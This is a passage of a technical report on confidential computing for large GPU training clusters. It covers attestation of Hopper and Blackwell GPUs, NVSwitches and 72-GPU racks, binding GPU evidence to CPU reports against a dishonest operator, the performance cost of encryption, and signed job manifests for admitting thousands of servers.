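Nertney and Mandakolathur list TEE-IO as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU and "supported firmware and driver releases", but elsewhere in the same document they describe it as a future feature. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month describe a bounce buffer for every supported mode on both Hopper and Blackwell. The newer DGX Rubin NVL8 with Xeon 6 processors also protects the CPU–GPU path with an "Encrypted Bounce Buffer", according to *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8*, a March 2026 news item from Tom's Hardware.

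Linux support has arrived in stages. Version 6.19 of the kernel added link encryption for AMD servers, but only a basic framework for TDISP. Kardashevskiy's patches for the VM side are the second of four planned phases. The third adds direct access to private memory, and the fourth adds device attestation, with certificates and measurements. For Intel servers, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption in March for version 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive". By November 8, Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, had released the second test version of 7.4. It is unclear whether 7.3 or 7.4 can assign a device to a confidential VM on either platform.

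The main Linux releases are not enough to establish whether TEE-IO is in production use, because vendors also ship modified kernels, such as the host kernel that NVIDIA required for TDX in August 2025. The clearest evidence comes from a June 2026 test on a Xeon 6 server with Blackwell B200 GPUs and TDX module 2.0.14. The testers wrote that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping for their setup. Bounce buffers therefore appear to be the production method in late 2026, while TEE-IO appears to be still in preparation. A customer whose provider advertises TEE-IO should ask exactly which CPU, GPU, firmware, driver and kernels it uses, and whether both chip makers support that combination.

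### The price of the bounce buffer

Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai ran that test for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Their server had two Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, and they ran each workload on it with protection on and off, using the same disks. One test sent blocks of different sizes over PCIe to or from a single protected GPU.

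| Size of each transfer | Speed |
|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s |

Small transfers are slow because the cipher takes 3 to 6 microseconds to set up, regardless of transfer size. Large transfers level off near 10 GB/s because the encryption for each GPU runs on one CPU core at a time. Adding threads does not help. Throughput to the GPU was 10.2 GB/s with either one or four threads and only 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. But each GPU has its own session, so a server can load several GPUs at once.

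In a passage on links between GPUs in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid report a much lower speed of 3.5 GB/s to the GPU with protection, compared with 51.6 GB/s without it. They do not give the transfer size, number of threads or type of memory for this comparison, or explain why the protected speed differs from the earlier 10 GB/s result. Smaller transfers might explain the difference, since 3.5 GB/s falls between the first test's results for 64 KB and 256 KB. If 51.6 GB/s is a fair baseline for both results, protection slows large transfers by a factor of about 5 using the 10 GB/s figure, or about 15 using the 3.5 GB/s figure.

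When loading a model, the slowdown is tolerable either way. Filling the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200 would take about 4 seconds without protection and, with it, 18 seconds at 10 GB/s or 52 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Training jobs also copy the model back regularly to save their progress, so the delay recurs. These figures come from Blackwell GPUs and give only a rough idea of the slowdown on the Hopper cluster.

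Protecting the link can add more delay to frequent small operations than to bulk transfers. Each CPU command to run a program on the GPU also crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 with it. With all eight GPUs in one protected group, a command took about 31 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When the CPU recorded all the commands once and then submitted them as a single unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, the factor fell to 1.04.

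Software design explains much of the remaining variation. One protected B200 lost 34 to 39% of its throughput when serving an 8-billion-parameter language model with unmodified software. The program had to wait for each new token to be copied to the CPU before it could continue. Asad and Grunseid then moved this copying to a separate thread and tested the modified software on a 72-billion-parameter model. Across ten combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) found a much larger overhead on an H200, a Hopper GPU. The overhead fell from 62.8% with one request at a time to 35.0% with 64. The two groups used different models and serving software, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the GPUs themselves.

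These results apply to answering requests, where the CPU and GPU constantly exchange small messages. In the eight-GPU training runs, Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. PCIe encryption is therefore a weak reason to turn off protection for a large training job if the software keeps the model in GPU memory and bundles its commands.

### Two valid reports from two servers

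Encryption protects the link from outsiders, but a remote verifier can't use it to determine which GPU is at the other end. Suppose an operator has two servers. Server A runs the customer's approved VM, but its GPU has old firmware with a known flaw. Server B has a GPU that would pass every check. If the verifier collects the two reports separately, the operator can supply the CPU report from server A and the GPU report from server B. Both reports are genuine, but the customer's data goes to the flawed GPU in server A.

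Neither report shows whether the CPU and GPU belong to the same server. Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates identify chips, and a CPU report has no built-in field for the GPU that the VM uses. A combined attestation token can include a field declaring that all its parts are bound together, but that declaration is only as reliable as the check supporting it.

The simplest countermeasure is to send both devices the same nonce. The operator can get around it by forwarding the nonce to server B, which takes a fraction of a second. Like photographs of two people each holding today's newspaper, a shared nonce shows that the reports are fresh but not where the devices are.

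The shared nonce still lets a verifier that handles thousands of reports tell which ones answer the same request, and it prevents anyone from pairing today's CPU report with last month's GPU report. To establish that the CPU and GPU belong to one server, the verifier needs evidence that one device has interacted with the other.

### Putting the GPU evidence inside the CPU report

The CPU report's 64-byte data field offers a way to connect the two. The VM first collects the GPU's signed report. It then hashes the report together with the nonce and its own public key, and puts the result in the field:

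report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ VM's public key ‖ GPU evidence)

SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes, so the hash fills the field. The VM sends the verifier the CPU report and the full GPU evidence. The verifier checks the signatures on both and recomputes the hash. If it matches the hash in the CPU report, software inside that VM had this GPU evidence when it requested the report. The operator can no longer swap one GPU report for another on the way to the verifier.

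However, the CPU signs those 64 bytes without interpreting them, so a program in the VM could download the GPU report from server B, hash it and obtain a valid CPU report. The hash also does not show where the VM will send its data. One healthy GPU could supply reports for many VMs, and the verifier would detect this only if it compared GPU identities across servers. Nesting is therefore reliable only if the software that collects the GPU report can be trusted.

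Targon, a network through which anonymous owners rent out GPU servers, is a commercial example. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*. Most of them work for Manifold Labs, which runs the network, and two work for Intel. They assume that a server's owner has full physical control of it and may be malicious.

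Manifold Labs prepares the VM and encrypts its disk before the owner receives it. It also computes the expected TDX measurements of the boot software and stores them with the disk key in a key broker service. The VM can unlock its disk only after the broker has matched its measurements. Once the VM is running, a check of the GPUs proceeds as follows:

1. A validator, one of the network's independent checking parties, sends the VM a nonce.
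2. Software in the VM uses NVIDIA's attestation tools to obtain a signed report on all attached GPUs.
3. It combines the GPU report with details of the server, such as the GPU specifications, and puts the result in the user data field of a TDX quote. The quote also has to cover the nonce.
4. It sends the quote and the server details to the validator. The validator has no access key for Intel Trust Authority, so it forwards everything to the key broker.
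5. The broker has Intel Trust Authority verify the quote and receives a signed token in return.
6. The broker checks the token's signature, compares the TDX measurements with the expected values and validates the GPU report.
7. If every check passes, the network marks the server as live and can send it work. A single failure takes the server offline.

The network repeats this check while the server is in use.

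Patidar and colleagues write that the combined data goes into the user data field, but they don't explain how a full GPU report would fit into its 64 bytes. The obvious solution is to put a hash in the field and send the full report alongside, as in the formula above. The sender and the verifier would also have to agree on the exact order and encoding of the data, because a single different byte would change the hash.

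Most of the security in this design comes from the controlled VM. The owner cannot read the disk or install a program of their choice on it, so the program that collects the GPU report should be the one that Manifold Labs supplied. If any VM could produce an accepted quote, the owner could write a program that fetched a GPU report from elsewhere. Disk encryption does not necessarily reveal that someone has restored an older copy of the same disk, which is one of the attacks Patidar and colleagues expect.

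The system also ties each VM to an internet address. After the first successful check, the key broker records the address and rejects later requests from any other. If the address changes, the VM becomes permanently unusable and the owner has to request a new VM. This makes it harder to copy the disk to a machine elsewhere. But an owner could put two servers behind the same address, so the check does not prove that a GPU and a CPU are in the same machine.

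Patidar and colleagues' claim that the GPU report confirms active hardware encryption of GPU memory also needs a correction. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper does not encrypt the memory on the GPU package but protects it by blocking access. The paper by Patidar and colleagues is good evidence that someone has built nested attestation and runs it commercially. However, they report no attempts to attack the system, so the paper does not show how well the design withstands a determined owner.

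### Measured software that holds the session key

Nesting is vulnerable because a GPU report is just data, which anyone can copy. A session key is a better basis for binding because only the two devices in the key exchange have it. If the VM encrypts its data with a key it shares with one particular GPU, the operator gains nothing by substituting a report from a different GPU.

As with any GPU check run from inside the VM, the CPU evidence must first cover the GPU driver and the checking program. The driver then agrees on a session key with the GPU, and the checking program obtains and verifies the GPU's report. The program must also confirm that the report comes from the GPU that holds the session key. On Hopper, one processor on the chip takes part in the key exchange and another signs the report, so the program should check that the certificates for both lead back to the same device identity.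 If every step succeeds, the program sets the GPU to the ready state and puts a hash of the evidence in the CPU report.

The attack with two servers now fails. If the VM has a session with server A's GPU, the report from server B carries the wrong identity. If the operator connects the VM to server B's GPU instead, the data goes to the healthy GPU, and the flawed one cannot read it.

The method also deals with a GPU being swapped after the first check. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can detach a GPU from one VM and attach it to another. A replacement GPU doesn't have the session key, and resetting the original GPU destroys its keys. In either case, the VM has to start a new session, and its software must repeat the whole check before sending any data. A driver that reconnected to any available GPU without a new check would undo the binding.

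EnclaveX, built by Schambach and colleagues, follows this approach. The VM's startup measurements cover a kernel module. This module has the GPU driver attest the GPUs, then sends the VM and GPU reports to a central service that runs in its own protected environment. If both reports pass, the service gives the module a signing key. The module then measures the AI application and signs the measurement, and the service releases the application's secrets only after checking the signed measurement.

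The last step guards against administrators who can log in to the VM. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, can open a command line inside a running confidential VM. If the operator's staff keep this access, a correct startup measurement does not show what they did afterwards, so it is not enough to show that the software still interacts correctly with the GPU. EnclaveX therefore gives the secrets to the application instead of the whole VM, and it disables the kernel's functions for copying out memory.

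The trusted computing base is large because it includes the VM's operating system and NVIDIA's driver, and a bug in either could break the binding. An operator who extracted a CPU's signing key could forge the software measurements.

Even when everything works, the method does not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same server. The host relays the encrypted messages between them and could in principle forward them to a GPU in another building. For a customer who wants to protect model weights, this would reduce speed but not expose the weights, since only the GPU that passed the check could decrypt them. But an inspector using the method to count the GPUs in a particular hall would get the wrong number.

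This is nevertheless the strongest binding available to the example cluster. Each VM would hold sessions with its eight GPUs, and the verifier would accept the GPU results only if the CPU evidence covered the driver and the checking program. Adding the hash of the GPU evidence adds almost no overhead and gives the verifier a record it can check on its own.

### What TEE-IO adds to the binding

TEE-IO moves part of this work out of the VM's software. The CPU's security manager authenticates the GPU, installs the keys at both ends of the PCIe link, and can then confirm to the VM which device is there. A bug in the GPU driver can no longer cause one device to be mistaken for another at this stage. If the host changes the locked settings, the interface leaves the run state and the GPU loses access to private memory.

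The connection is also closer to the hardware, because the keys are in the PCIe ports of the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU accesses that CPU's memory directly. Forwarding this traffic to a distant machine would be much harder than forwarding messages from a shared buffer. The checks still don't measure distance, though. PCIe can run through switches and external cables, so a GPU in a neighboring chassis could pass them too.

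The VM still has to decide whether to accept the device. Malicious software in the VM could accept a GPU with flawed firmware, so the verifier needs the same evidence about the VM's software as before. The verifier also has to learn what the VM decided. AMD describes SEV-TIO as a way for the VM to establish trust in a device, which leaves open how a party outside the server gets proof of that trust. The VM could put the device evidence in its CPU report, as in the nested design, or use a standard format such as Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati's draft for device assignment.

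TEE-IO can therefore replace the driver's session key as the link between CPU and GPU, but a remote verifier still needs measured software and a hash in the CPU report. TEE-IO also works one device at a time. If eight GPUs each pass this check with the same VM, they are all bound to that VM, but the PCIe keys do not protect the data the GPUs send one another over NVLink.

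## Extending the check to NVLink and NVSwitch, in one server and in one rack

GPUs that train a model together exchange intermediate results many times per step. In the example cluster, this traffic within a server runs over NVLink through the four NVSwitches and bypasses the confidential VM.

The check depends on the hardware generation. Hopper GPUs exchange data over NVLink unencrypted, so the verifier has to check the switches too. Blackwell servers encrypt this traffic, which appears to make switch reports unnecessary. In the newest racks, one NVLink network joins 72 GPUs across many computers, so no single VM controls them all.

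### Hopper: eight GPUs, four switches and unencrypted links

NVIDIA's original confidential mode for Hopper gives each VM a single GPU. NVIDIA's release notes list direct traffic between GPUs as unsupported in that mode, so most large training jobs can't use it. Protected PCIe solves this by giving one VM all eight GPUs and all four switches. When announcing the general release of Protected PCIe, NVIDIA said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance and had extended attestation to the switches.

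The switches need attesting because every switch handles unencrypted data, including partial results and often pieces of the model's weights. Malicious switch firmware could copy this data, send it to the wrong port or change a number, and the GPUs' own reports would look no different. The switches therefore belong to the trusted computing base, and the verifier needs their identities, firmware and settings.

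According to NVIDIA's developer guide *Attestation*, checking a switch requires a VM with several GPUs joined by NVSwitch, an LS10 switch (the Hopper-generation chip) and a switch driver that supports Protected PCIe. A separate tool, the `ppcie-verifier`, performs the check. The measurements also cover the operating mode of each GPU and switch. This matters because a genuine switch with approved firmware would be little use if its settings still let the host control it.

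Protected PCIe restricts what a job can use. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, is the only such library that works in this mode. GPUs can exchange data directly only over NVLink, so unencrypted traffic between them cannot fall back to PCIe, a bus for which analyzers are common. Programs also lose multicast, which lets a switch deliver one GPU's data to several others at once.

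According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the driver fails to load if someone sets the GPUs' ready state back to 0 after attestation, and only a reset of the whole VM fixes this. All 13 reports for that server then have to be collected again. The ready state also doesn't prove that a check succeeded, because GPUs in developer-tools mode start with it on. A verifier that reads the GPU reports will detect this mode, since attestation fails in it.

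### How a verifier checks the topology

Twelve valid reports do not show that eight GPUs and four switches form one server. The session keys bind each GPU to the VM, but they leave open how the GPUs connect to one another. NVIDIA's sample run ends with a successful topology check but doesn't list the comparisons behind it. A sound check needs at least these four:

1. Count. The verifier expects eight GPU reports and four switch reports. Protected PCIe allows no other layout, so a server with seven GPUs is a failed server, not a smaller valid one.

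2. No duplicates. In NVIDIA's sample, all eight GPU reports contain the same nonce, so one healthy GPU could answer eight times and produce eight fresh reports. The verifier has to compare the identities in the certificates. Slot numbers supplied by software are not enough.

3. The right peers. Each Hopper GPU has links to all four switches, which makes 32 GPU–switch pairs per server. The verifier needs evidence that every GPU connects to these four switches and every switch to these eight GPUs. Without it, four of the GPUs could be in the next server.

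4. The right mode. All 12 devices have to be in Protected PCIe mode, because a single exception could give the host a way in.

Checking the peers is the hardest part, because something has to supply the list of connections. If each device puts its neighbors' identities in its signed report, software in the VM cannot change them. If the driver compiles the list instead, the list is only as reliable as the driver, so the verifier needs CPU evidence that covers the driver.

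The same applies to the fabric manager, the software that configures the switches and decides which GPUs can reach each other. In Protected PCIe, the VM controls the switches, so the fabric manager can run inside it. The customer should include the fabric manager and its settings in the measured VM image. Otherwise someone could change the routes after a successful check without changing any device's firmware.

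A topology check can fail without any tampering. NVIDIA's release notes describe a fault in version 1.6.0 of the Hopper server firmware that made a GPU or switch more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus during a power cycle. The verifier would then count seven GPUs or three switches, and the operator would have to reboot the server. Version 1.7.0 fixed the fault, and NVIDIA recommends 1.8.0 or newer.

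### Tapping the unencrypted links

Attesting the switches does nothing to protect the wires between them and the GPUs. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, and named three practical obstacles:

- NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain an analyzer that can decode it.
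- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the analyzer.
- The modification might slow the link or corrupt data, and the user might notice.

The reply called the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

These obstacles would probably stop a thief with an hour in the data center. They are much weaker against an operator who owns the servers, can take one away for a month and can blame corrupted data on ordinary hardware faults. The writer of the reply is only assuming that NVLink analyzers are hard to get. A tap that worked on one board would also fit the other 1,023 servers.

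One tapped server might expose all the weights if every server works on a full copy of the model, but the attacker gets only one share if the model is spread over a hundred servers. The reply also does not discuss deliberate changes to the data. Unlike the encrypted PCIe traffic, data on unencrypted NVLink has no authentication tag, only ordinary error checks that use no secret key.

Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against devices inserted into buses "such as PCIe and DDR memory" but exclude sophisticated physical attacks, which probably include an NVLink tap on a modified circuit board. Protected PCIe is therefore a reasonable choice for a customer who fears hackers, other tenants or a curious administrator, but hardware that encrypts NVLink is a better choice for one who distrusts the operator itself.

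### Blackwell: encrypted links and fewer reports

NVIDIA described such hardware well before customers could use it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that a VM could have up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes supported only one B200 per VM. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who reported that NVLink did not show up in a confidential VM with eight GPUs was told that support would come in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption.

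NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its design for confidential containers, now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from July 2026, also names the newer B300.

It is less clear whether the verifier still has to check the switches. NVIDIA's attestation guide documents switch attestation only for the LS10 chip in Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA's July post describes the evidence for a Blackwell server as the GPU's report combined with the CPU's measurements, with no switch report. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the VM receives the GPUs on Blackwell, and both the GPUs and the switches on Hopper. All three sources suggest that the design treats a Blackwell switch as an untrusted carrier.

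That is safe only if the data stays encrypted all the way from one GPU to the other. If each link had its own encryption, the switch would decrypt the data and encrypt it again for the next link, and its firmware would matter as much as on Hopper. Neither the white paper nor the July post states where the encryption ends. The loss of multicast is only weak evidence of end-to-end encryption. A switch cannot easily combine or reinterpret data that it cannot read, but multicast is also unavailable on Hopper, where the switches handle plaintext.

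NVIDIA's documented procedure for a B200 server therefore involves nine reports, one from the VM and eight from the GPUs. A cluster of 1,024 such servers has 9,216 signers instead of 13,312. A customer with valuable weights should still ask NVIDIA whether the switches ever hold a decryption key. Even a switch without keys can drop or delay traffic and measure how much data moves between each pair of GPUs.

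The topology check also changes, because without switch reports the verifier cannot compare the two sides of each connection. It can still count GPUs and reject duplicates. NVIDIA's container design requires all GPUs on a host to belong to the same VM, so the expected number is eight. Encryption can partly replace the comparison, because a GPU outside the group would not have the keys. The verifier then depends on the software and firmware that decide which GPUs receive the keys, which is another reason to require evidence for the driver.

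### The price of encrypting NVLink

Asad and Grunseid measured a noticeable performance loss when they compared four B200s with protection on and off. According to the forum thread on Blackwell, however, performance does not degrade, because NVLink has dedicated hardware that encrypts at or near full speed. In the table, the copy engine is hardware that only moves data, though the compute cores can also copy data. In an all-reduce, the GPUs add up their results and each receives the total. In an all-to-all, each GPU sends a different piece of data to every other GPU.

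| Measurement | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write, copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read, compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write, compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

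Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all, but the speeds they list give losses of 16% and 13%. With the corrected percentages, both operations lose more than the copy engine does, which contradicts their claim that these group operations lose less than single copies because the GPUs can overlap many transfers.

Encryption slows model serving only slightly overall if the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, using prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests. With the model split across eight GPUs, encryption reduced throughput by 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. With four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%, and the server still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. These figures are medians of five runs. Single runs with the same eight-GPU settings gave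 losses of 1.1% and 4.8%, so small differences elsewhere in the paper are weak evidence of a real effect.

The loss grows when answers are short. With answers of 256 tokens, it reached 14.4% on eight GPUs. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the whole prompt at once, and this step makes up a larger share of the total work when the answer is short.

The loss also depends on how the software divides the model among GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid split some of MiniMax-M2.7's layers across pairs of GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with prompts of about 32,000. For another model, they avoided splitting the attention layers, which relate the tokens to one another, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The two tests used different models and different numbers of GPUs, so they don't isolate the effect of splitting, but the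 opposite trends are consistent with traffic between GPUs causing the loss.

NVIDIA's own test on eight-GPU B300 hardware gave similar results. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, with a median of 3.5%. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level.

Training slows down more, by 10 to 13% on eight GPUs according to Asad and Grunseid. With 16-bit numbers, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without it, a 13% increase. A step for a model of about 43 billion parameters, which uses only some of its parts for each token, took 11% longer. Their summary omits a third result, in which the step took 24% longer when the 41-billion-parameter model used 8-bit numbers for part of the work. They recommend 16-bit numbers for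 protected training, and in their test those were slightly faster even without protection.

If the four-GPU measurements also hold for eight GPUs, lower NVLink bandwidth alone is unlikely to explain these slowdowns. It would explain the 13% result only if the GPUs spent about 70% of each step on all-reduce operations. The 24% result exceeds the slowdown of even a step consisting only of transfers, which would take at most about 22% longer at the speeds in the table. The longer delay for small transfers probably contributes, and the slower commands from the CPU may too.

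A cluster of 8,192 B200s with a slowdown of 11 to 13% would do as much work as roughly 7,200 to 7,400 unprotected ones, before counting any further slowdown from the network between servers. The Hopper cluster avoids the NVLink part of this slowdown because its links are not encrypted.

### What NVIDIA has announced for 72-GPU racks

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at the CES trade show in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the rack encrypts every bus and is the first to offer confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and the NVLink network. The article is more cautious about attestation, saying its benefits depend on whether the claims hold up in production.

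NVIDIA's product page describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as "now in full production", but this does not show that a customer can turn on confidential computing for a whole rack and verify it today.

NVIDIA's October 2026 announcement is a better guide to availability. Besides the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack, Sina's report lists two eight-GPU Rubin servers as newly supported, the HGX Rubin NVL8 with x86 processors and the DGX Rubin NVL8. Google Cloud planned to extend support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 NVL72 racks. The report doesn't mention the Vera Rubin NVL72, but a short news item could have left it out, so its absence is only weak evidence that support was not ready.

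| System | What NVIDIA has announced | Support in the container documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper server, eight GPUs | General release of Protected PCIe | H100 and H200 |
| B200 server, eight GPUs | Encrypted NVLink | Yes |
| Rubin NVL8 server | Support announced in October 2026 | Not listed |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack | Support announced in October 2026 | Not listed |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | One security domain for the whole rack | Not listed |

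The documentation in the last column covers only confidential containers. NVIDIA also offers confidential VMs and Confidential Bare Metal, and the news report does not specify which of the three works on which system. A rack missing from this list could therefore still support one of the other two.

The racks' Grace and Vera CPUs are NVIDIA's own Arm-based processors, so they have neither Intel TDX nor AMD SEV-SNP. A verifier for a rack therefore needs a different kind of CPU report, with its own certificates and reference values. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still required Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP for confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell. A reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, said that the lack of support on the small GB10 chip did not apply to all Grace Blackwell chips. The racks may therefore support confidential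 computing, but the reply doesn't describe what evidence their CPUs would provide.

NVIDIA's release notes for the GB200 NVL72 already list a signed file of reference values alongside the firmware for a management controller. An operator can use such a file to check the platform's firmware, but a tenant would also need evidence about the CPU software and the GPUs that process its data.

### How many VMs and reports one rack involves

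NVIDIA presents the Vera Rubin rack as one security domain, but an ordinary VM cannot extend across several compute trays, because each tray is a separate computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA calls the GB300 NVL72 rack a multi-node system in its release notes, which also list the host software for the compute trays. A standard rack has 18 trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs.

NVIDIA's announcements and release notes do not give the number of VMs, but the layout suggests at least 18 for a full rack. With one VM per tray, the verifier would receive 18 CPU reports and 72 GPU reports, or 90 in total. Nine Hopper servers have the same number of GPUs and produce 117 reports, 36 of them from switches. A job on 8,192 GPUs would need 114 racks and produce about 10,260 reports. These are estimates, since one VM per CPU would double the number of CPU reports and switch reports would add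 more.

Confidential Bare Metal might use no VMs. NVIDIA describes the infrastructure provider as outside the trusted boundary in this option. Each tray would still have to provide evidence of which software it had started, so the number of reports would probably stay about the same.

The larger change is in binding. In an eight-GPU server, software in one VM can check every GPU before any of them exchanges data. In a rack, the VM on the first tray would have its own sessions with only four GPUs, but those GPUs could exchange data over NVLink with the other 68. That VM needs assurance that the other VMs have approved software and have checked their own GPUs. For a full rack, a verifier would look for 72 different GPU identities, each assigned to exactly one of the 18 VMs, and for evidence that all the GPUs belong to the same NVLink group.

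That group is set in the fabric software. NVIDIA's driver release notes describe partitions, which divide a rack's GPUs into groups, and distinguish compute nodes from switch nodes. The switches are therefore no longer devices inside one tenant's VM, and the operator probably runs the software that manages them. In the default partition mode, a GPU needs a reset before it can move to another partition. The reset destroys its session keys, so the GPU cannot carry a working session out of a customer's group. NVIDIA also offers a "trusted" partition mode with different rules for such moves, so a verifier should know which mode is active.

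Encryption limits the damage from a wrong partition setting, as long as only approved GPUs receive the keys. If the operator added another customer's GPU to the group, that GPU could send and receive traffic but not decrypt it. Without encryption, the partition setting would be the main barrier between two customers in the same rack, and the verifier would need signed evidence of the setting.

A rack also needs a more flexible rule for missing parts. According to the same release notes, the NVLink network can keep running at reduced bandwidth with one switch tray broken or removed. A verifier that required every switch, as it should on Hopper, would reject a rack that still works. The customer could accept the missing tray and still require all 72 GPUs, because losing a switch slows the job, while replacing a GPU changes which device receives the data.

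## Admitting thousands of servers to one job

After all 1,024 servers pass their checks, the verifier has 1,024 good results, but each describes only one server. The operator could have split the servers between two jobs that use the same approved image, and all the measurements would still match. One server could be exchanging data with an unlisted 1,025th machine. Or the right servers could be working together but sending unencrypted gradients (the numbers that determine how each training step changes the weights) through the operator's switches.

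To exclude the second job and the extra machine, the customer has to fix a list of members in advance, and the members have to enforce it on every connection. The servers also have to encrypt the gradients they send over the scale-out network, the InfiniBand or Ethernet network that joins them. Software for managing membership exists, but fast encrypted traffic between confidential GPU servers is much further from ready.

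### The job manifest

A job manifest is a signed list of what may take part in one job. For the example cluster, it would need to contain:

- the approved measurements of the VM, including the root hash of the training image
- the approved firmware for the GPUs and switches
- the identities of the 1,024 servers, 8,192 GPUs and 4,096 switches
- the ranks that each server holds
- the outside addresses that members may contact, for example to save the model
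- the keys that can authorize a change to the manifest

A training program identifies each of its processes by a number, called its rank. With one process per GPU, the ranks run from 0 to 8,191.

Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs confidential containers on Kubernetes, has a manifest of this kind. Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods. In the version that Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* describes, the file identifies each pod by a hash of its startup document, which includes a runtime policy. According to Edgeless Systems, the policy fixes which container images may run, which environment variables and storage mounts they may use, and which calls the host may make into the VM. The manifest also contains the accepted CPU measurements, and an optional list can restrict the deployment to particular processors. If the customer leaves that list empty, the processor's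 identity doesn't matter.

This file would not be enough for the training job. It has no reference values for GPUs, so measured software in the VM would have to check the GPUs. The only role it accepts is "coordinator", so it cannot record that server 417 holds ranks 3,336 to 3,343. It also does not limit the number of copies of a pod. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* describes how new copies can join automatically, after a check, as an application grows. That is convenient for a website, but a claim about exactly 8,192 GPUs needs a limit on copies.

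### From evidence to a certificate

The coordinator is a program that compares each server with the manifest and admits those that match. It runs in a confidential VM of its own, so the customer can attest it like any other. Admission could work as follows:

1. The customer attests the coordinator and sends it the signed manifest.
2. The VM on each server creates a key pair, obtains a nonce from the coordinator and checks its own GPUs and switches. It puts a hash of the nonce, the public key and the device evidence in its CPU report.
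3. The coordinator checks all 13 reports against the manifest. It also confirms that it has not already admitted any of these devices.
4. It assigns the server its eight ranks and issues a certificate for the VM's public key. The certificate contains the ranks and a hash of the manifest. The private key never leaves the VM.
5. Once it has filled all 1,024 places, the coordinator signs the complete roster and sends it to the members. They start training only if the roster contains 1,024 servers and 8,192 different ranks.
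6. Members connect to each other over mutual TLS, a version of the protocol behind secure websites in which both sides present a certificate. A member refuses any peer whose certificate is missing, belongs to another job or does not match the roster.

Contrast already covers much of the last step. According to Edgeless Systems' *Certificate authority*, each verified pod receives a certificate, which it uses for mutual TLS with other pods in the same deployment.

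The duplicate check in step 3 prevents one approved server from filling two places. EnclaveX has a similar safeguard, which ensures that only one copy of a given VM can be active. Schambach and colleagues give each new VM its own policy with a unique identifier, and their central service marks the VM and its GPUs as attested once they pass.

The coordinator, not the cluster's ordinary management software, should supply the ranks. Training programs commonly read their rank and the total number of processes from environment variables. NVIDIA warns that in its container design, such variables can be manipulated unless the customer delivers them as sealed secrets. An operator who changed the total from 8,192 to 4,096 and renumbered half the servers could run two smaller jobs with the same approved software, but a signed roster would prevent both from starting.

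The certificates must also stop working when the manifest changes. In MarbleRun, another Edgeless Systems product, every manifest update creates a new intermediate certificate, which is used to authenticate members' certificates. Members from before the update cannot communicate with updated ones, according to Edgeless Systems. Contrast also has a long-lived root certificate above its intermediate one, according to Edgeless Systems' *Service mesh*. Members of a training job should check their peers against the certificate for the current manifest, because checking against a long-lived root could also accept members admitted under an old manifest.

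### One coordinator or 523,776 pairs

The servers could also attest one another without a coordinator. With 1,024 servers, there are 1,024 × 1,023 ÷ 2 = 523,776 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions.

| | One coordinator | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Server checks | 1,024 | 1,047,552 |
| Device reports to check | 13,312 | 13,618,176 |
| Fresh reports each GPU must sign | 1 | 1,023 |
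| Further checks if one server joins | 1 | 2,048 |
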